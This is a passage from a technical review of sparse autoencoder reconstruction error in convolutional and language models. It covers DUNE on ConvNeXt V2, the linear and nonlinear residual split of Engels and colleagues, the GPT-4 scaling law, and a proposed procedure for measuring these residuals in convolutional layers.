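On ConvNeXt V2, the only convolutional network tested, DUNE's advantage largely disappeared. Exact splitting preserved the network's function but made the units hardly more predictable. DUNE's subunits scored 18.5 on the same measure, against 18.2 for the original channels and 33.0 for the matching pursuit SAE. In ratings by three vision-language models of how coherent each unit's top images were, DUNE ranked fourth of six, behind three of the four SAEs. It came first only on a measure of how similar those images are in the network's own representation.

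The subunits are also dense. They have no threshold, so nearly all of them are nonzero at every position. The last stage of ConvNeXt V2 has 1,024 channels, which makes about 7,800 subunits, while most of the SAEs used about 20 latents. An interpreter who looks only at the 20 largest subunits leaves the rest as a new residual. Because subunits can be negative, this residual can be larger in magnitude than the original value. If a channel's value of 1 is the sum of 3 and −2, dropping the −2 leaves 3, an error of 2. A fair comparison with SAEs would keep only the k largest subunits at each position and plot accuracy against k, which the paper doesn't do.

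DUNE also splits each channel separately. A feature that the network spreads over 50 channels can appear as 50 subunits, each carrying a fraction of it, whereas an SAE could represent it with one latent. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy and note that after pruning it, the reconstruction would no longer be exact. So far the method covers only linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, not the 3×3 filters of a ResNet or the 7×7 filters of a ConvNeXt. The same arithmetic would work for larger filters, since they are also weighted sums. It might then separate features by how they are arranged across positions.

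Density matters less if the researcher already has a specific question. In the captioning model, Bağcı and colleagues asked whether an object was present, ranked subunits by their estimated effect on the answer, and set those that supported "yes" to zero. This removed the object from 69% of captions and kept 56% of the other objects. The best SAE setting removed it from 53% and kept 60%, a slightly worse balance by their combined measure. Without a specific question, someone who wants to know what a position represents would still have thousands of active subunits to examine.

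## The same measurements on language models

Language-model researchers have studied both the size and the contents of the unexplained residual. The most detailed study, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), examined 329 public SAEs for the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It found that a linear function of the original activation predicts much of what these SAEs miss.

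### Splitting the residual with a regression

Let r = x − x̂ be the residual. Engels and colleagues searched for the matrix B and the offset c that give the smallest squared error in:

r ≈ Bx + c

The prediction Bx + c is the linear part of the residual, and the rest, r − Bx − c, is the nonlinear part. B was fitted on 150,000 activation vectors and tested on 97,000 others.

The split helps to identify features that the dictionary lacks. If no latent represents a feature, and its direction is perpendicular to all others, the SAE always loses that feature's whole contribution. This loss is a linear function of x, so the regression predicts it perfectly. The result differs if a latent exists but misses weak activity. Suppose a feature has a strength of 0, 1 or 4 equally often, and its latent fires only above 2:

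| Feature's strength | Residual with no latent | Residual with a latent that misses weak activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Share of variance that the regression predicts | 100% | 8% |

The network represents the feature along a single direction in both cases. "Nonlinear" therefore describes how the SAE's error depends on the activation and doesn't imply that the network's features are nonlinear.

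In the language models, the regression predicted between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, with lower shares for wider dictionaries and for higher L0. Shrinkage alone does not explain this linear error, although some reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. If it did, the predicted residual would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

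The residual's squared length was easier to predict than the residual itself. A linear function of x explained 70–95% of the variance in squared length, although results for individual layers were lower in the first and last few layers. Missing features would explain why a linear function predicts the squared length well. If a missing feature has a strength of either 0 or s, it adds 0 or s² to the squared length, which is s times its strength and therefore linear in that strength. The squared length of the nonlinear part was noticeably harder to predict, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features.

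### What remains as the dictionary grows

In a middle layer of each of two Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. In other layers it fell slightly. If an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, half of it linear, and a wider dictionary lowers the total to 22% while the nonlinear part stays at 15%, the linear part falls from half of the residual to about a third. This is why the residual becomes less predictable even though the SAE improves. Raising L0 did reduce the nonlinear part.

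Engels and colleagues suggest that the residual comes from features missing from the dictionary, dense activity that no sparse code can represent, and errors that the SAE makes with the latents it has. They expect the linear part to contain mostly missing features and dense activity, and the nonlinear part to contain mostly the SAE's own errors. To test this, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations with known features, then removed some dictionary entries and added noise. Their estimate of dense activity correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the SAE's own errors correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions.

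However, the method failed on sums of randomly chosen directions, even without noise. It therefore depends on how a network arranges its features, so anyone using it on a convolutional network would need to repeat the check on that network.

Other evidence that the two parts differ in kind is weaker, because the differences are small. New SAEs trained on each part left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part. Explanations of the latents were about five percentage points more accurate for the linear part.

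Encoding with gradient pursuit, a greedy search similar to matching pursuit, cut the unexplained variance by 3–5% but also left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If the nonlinear part consists of the SAE's own errors, they probably come less from the one-pass encoder than from the dictionary or the limit on L0. The outputs of SAEs on earlier components predicted another 4–14% of the nonlinear part, so those SAEs capture some of the information that the later one misses.

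Both parts of the error affect the model's output. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part. Each part restored the lost performance roughly in proportion to its size. This test doesn't show that the nonlinear part contains features, because adding it back could help either by returning missing information or by cancelling mistakes in the reconstruction.

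### The scaling law and the cost for GPT-4

Earlier in 2024, Gao and colleagues had found signs of an error that wider dictionaries can't remove. For SAEs on GPT-4 with n latents, k of them active, they fitted this formula to the unexplained share of the variance:

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term doesn't contain n, so it remains however wide the dictionary is. With the published constants, the formula gives these values:

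| Latents | Unexplained with k = 32 | Unexplained with k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

The last row extrapolates far beyond any dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained. They suggest that unstructured noise in the activations could cause the constant term. Continuous features might produce a similar curve, because the error on some of them falls so slowly with n that it looks almost constant. The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues measured accounts for only some of the floor. Their fitted curve for Gemma levelled off above that nonlinear error, which implies that some linear error would also remain in very wide dictionaries.

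At the same k, larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

Gao and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without the residual by replacing activations with the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent SAE. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The 98% loss-recovered score mentioned earlier came from this SAE.

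### SAEs for a single subject

A narrower range of inputs may leave fewer features for the dictionary to miss. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs from Gemma Scope, and replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions raised its loss less. Almost all the examples were multiple-choice questions in a uniform format, so part of the gain may come from the format rather than the medical content.

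The residual was also less linearly predictable, as expected if the dictionary had more of the relevant features. The paper's account of the nonlinear part is harder to follow, because it reports that this part makes up a larger share of the activations' total variance than with the general SAEs, yet also calls it smaller. The nonlinear part can grow while the whole residual shrinks. For example, a general SAE might leave 35% of the variance unexplained, with half of that nonlinear, and a medical SAE might leave 20%, with 90% of that nonlinear. The nonlinear part would then rise from 17.5% to 18% of the total variance.

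Sharma's SAE for aircraft photographs covers a similarly narrow subject, which may be part of why its explained variance is as high as 0.9978. The task would be harder for an SAE trained on all of ImageNet.

### Certifying that a reconstruction preserves predictions

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn the substitution test into a statistical guarantee. With unlimited test data, their bound is:

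original model's loss ≤ loss with reconstruction + loss gap + Δη

The loss gap is the average difference between the original and altered models' losses. The last term covers texts that need latents which never fired on a separate calibration set. η is the share of such texts, and Δ, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B, is the largest possible difference in loss. Researchers can measure the original model's loss directly, so the bound is useful only as a test of the SAE. If the bound is below the loss of random guessing, 16.97 bits for this model, the reconstruction preserves enough information to support some conclusion about the original model.

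The original loss was 5.29 bits. The results depended strongly on the layer:

| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Loss with reconstruction (bits) | Loss gap (bits) | Bound with unlimited data (bits) | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

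None of the tested layers from 4 to 16 can pass, however much test data one collects. A layer can fail even if its reconstructions are useful, because the bound effectively counts the loss gap twice, once in the altered model's loss and once as a separate term. At layer 16, the bound narrowly fails even though the altered model still predicts far better than random guessing.

To find out why early layers do worse, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and altered models a few blocks after the substitution. Reconstructions in late layers started closer to the original, and their error grew little in the blocks that followed. Later blocks severely amplified the error from reconstructions in early layers. However, the tests kept only the 64 largest latents at each position, whatever rule the SAE had used in training, which may have added error. In the same tests, results for GPT-2 Small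 varied much less between layers.

The convolutional substitution tests in the previous section all replaced late layers. If depth matters in convolutional networks as it does in Llama-3-8B, the small losses in ConvNeXt V2 and the mammogram classifier are weak evidence of how an SAE would affect an early layer. Early convolutional layers could also behave differently because they have finer grids and fewer channels.

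### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute about how harmful SAE errors are for their size. Researchers reported in 2024 that substituting SAE reconstructions raised a language model's loss more than random changes of the same length did. This suggested that SAEs tend to lose the information that matters most to the model's predictions. Follow-up work instead compared SAE errors with changes in the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen activations, and the errors no longer appeared unusually harmful.

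How harmful an SAE's error looks depends on what it is compared with. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, later layers use only 50 of them, and those 50 contain 80% of the variance. A completely random error has 5% of its squared length in those 50 dimensions. The difference between two activations has about 80% there, and so does the residual of an SAE that misses the same fraction of the variance in every dimension. That SAE would look much more harmful than random noise, even though it hasn't selectively lost important information.

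Under the fairer comparison, the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful disappears. The errors still do about as much damage as ordinary differences of the same size between activations, and those differences carry real information about the input.

A convolutional version of this test would need errors that are correlated between neighbouring positions. If researchers drew a separate random difference at each position, the errors would partly cancel when the next layer combined neighbouring positions. To keep the errors correlated, researchers could take the difference between two whole feature maps and scale it to the residual's length at each position.

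### Residuals for text and images

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* comes closest to directly comparing text and images. It reports results for TopK SAEs of the same width trained on 30 sets of representations from text and image models. The table shows some of the residuals for 8,192 latents and k = 32. COCO and CC3M are collections of captioned images.

| Encoder | Input | Residual on COCO | Residual on CC3M |
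|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Captions | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, text encoder | Captions | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| DINOv2-base | Images | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, image encoder | Images | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| ViT-MAE-huge | Images | 0.32 | 0.31 |

All of these encoders are transformers, so the table can't show any effect of convolution. On COCO, the image encoders have larger residuals than the text encoders. But on CC3M, ViT-MAE-huge, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, has a smaller residual than either text encoder. The gap between CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained together, also shrinks from 0.13 on COCO to 0.04 on CC3M. The difference between image and text encoders therefore depends on the captions as well as on the models.

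The SAEs also received only one vector per caption or image. For Gemma, this was the average of a middle layer's activations over all tokens, scaled to length 1. A photograph usually contains more detail than a one-sentence caption, so its vector probably needs more latents. Even with k = 128, DINOv2-base had a residual of 0.30, slightly above Gemma's with k = 32.

It is unclear whether these residuals are lengths or squared lengths, and whether they account for an offset shared by all the vectors. If they are lengths, Gemma's 0.28 on COCO is about 8% of the squared length, and DINOv2's 0.39 is about 15%. But if, for illustration, a shared offset made up 80% of the squared length for Gemma and 30% for DINOv2, the unexplained shares of the variance would be 38% and 22%, reversing the order. The table therefore doesn't show which encoder an SAE describes better.

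### What prevents a direct ranking

Comparing convolutional networks with language models is harder still, because the studies rarely measure comparable layers. Many language-model SAEs encode the full activation that one layer passes to the next, while several SAEs for convolutional networks encode only one block's contribution, a single branch, or an average over all positions. Depth also complicates the comparison, as the results for Llama-3-8B show.

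The choice of samples also changes the scores. Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Gorton favoured positions with large activations, and Sharma used only images of aircraft. An average over whole photographs, including plain backgrounds, would measure something different from any of these.

Equal L0 doesn't make the comparison fair either, because k = 32 is half the channels in ResNet-18's first stage but less than 1% of the dimensions in Llama-3-8B. Images may also need more active latents than text. *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for studying vision transformers, reports that effective vision SAEs can be much less sparse than language SAEs.

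The effects on the output are the hardest to compare. Language-model studies usually report the loss on every next token, while image studies often report accuracy on one label per photograph, which doesn't reflect a drop in confidence if the top label stays the same. *Prisma* found that reconstructions sometimes lowered a vision model's loss. The KL divergence could be computed the same way for both kinds of network, but an image classifier with 1,000 classes would still have a simpler task than a language model.

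Comparing two CLIP models could remove several of these differences. OpenAI released versions of CLIP with a ResNet-50 and with a vision transformer as the image encoder. For a 224 × 224 image, the ResNet-50's last feature map and the patches of ViT-B/32 both form a 7 × 7 grid, so researchers could use the same photographs, positions and output measure for both. Researchers would still need to vary the dictionary width and L0, because the ResNet has 2,048 channels at each position and the transformer has 768 dimensions.

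### Running the split on a convolutional layer

The explained variances published for ConvNeXt give only the total size of the residual. Dividing it into linear and nonlinear parts would take little extra computation once an SAE exists:

1. Choose photographs that the SAE didn't see in training, and divide them into one set for fitting and one for testing. Positions from the same photograph must stay together, because neighbouring activations are similar and would make the test too easy.
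2. Record the activation x and the residual r at every position.
3. Fit r ≈ Bx + c on the first set, using the same B and c at all positions.
4. On the second set, calculate how much of the residual's variance the regression predicts, and what share of the activations' total variance remains nonlinear.
5. Repeat this for several dictionary widths at the same L0, then for several values of L0 at the same width.
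6. Substitute the reconstruction alone, then the reconstruction plus each part of the residual, and measure the KL divergence each time.

Sharma's 2,000 test photographs would be enough for a first attempt. They contain 98,000 positions, so fitting on half of them would give about 64 vectors per channel. Engels and colleagues had at least 30 vectors per dimension, although their vectors may have been less alike than those from neighbouring image patches.

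Backgrounds could make the result misleading. Where no latent is active, the SAE returns only its offset b, so the residual is x − b, a linear function of the activation x. A feature map with many such positions could have a highly predictable residual even if the dictionary contains every important feature. Researchers should therefore report the split separately for positions with few and many active latents.

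Researchers could also measure how strongly each part of the residual correlates between neighbouring positions. A small nonlinear part could matter more than a larger linear one if its errors add up in the next layer's filters.

If the linear part is large and shrinks as the dictionary grows, the SAE probably lacks features that a wider dictionary could represent. If the nonlinear part dominates and hardly changes with width, adding latents is unlikely to help, and raising L0 would be the better next experiment.
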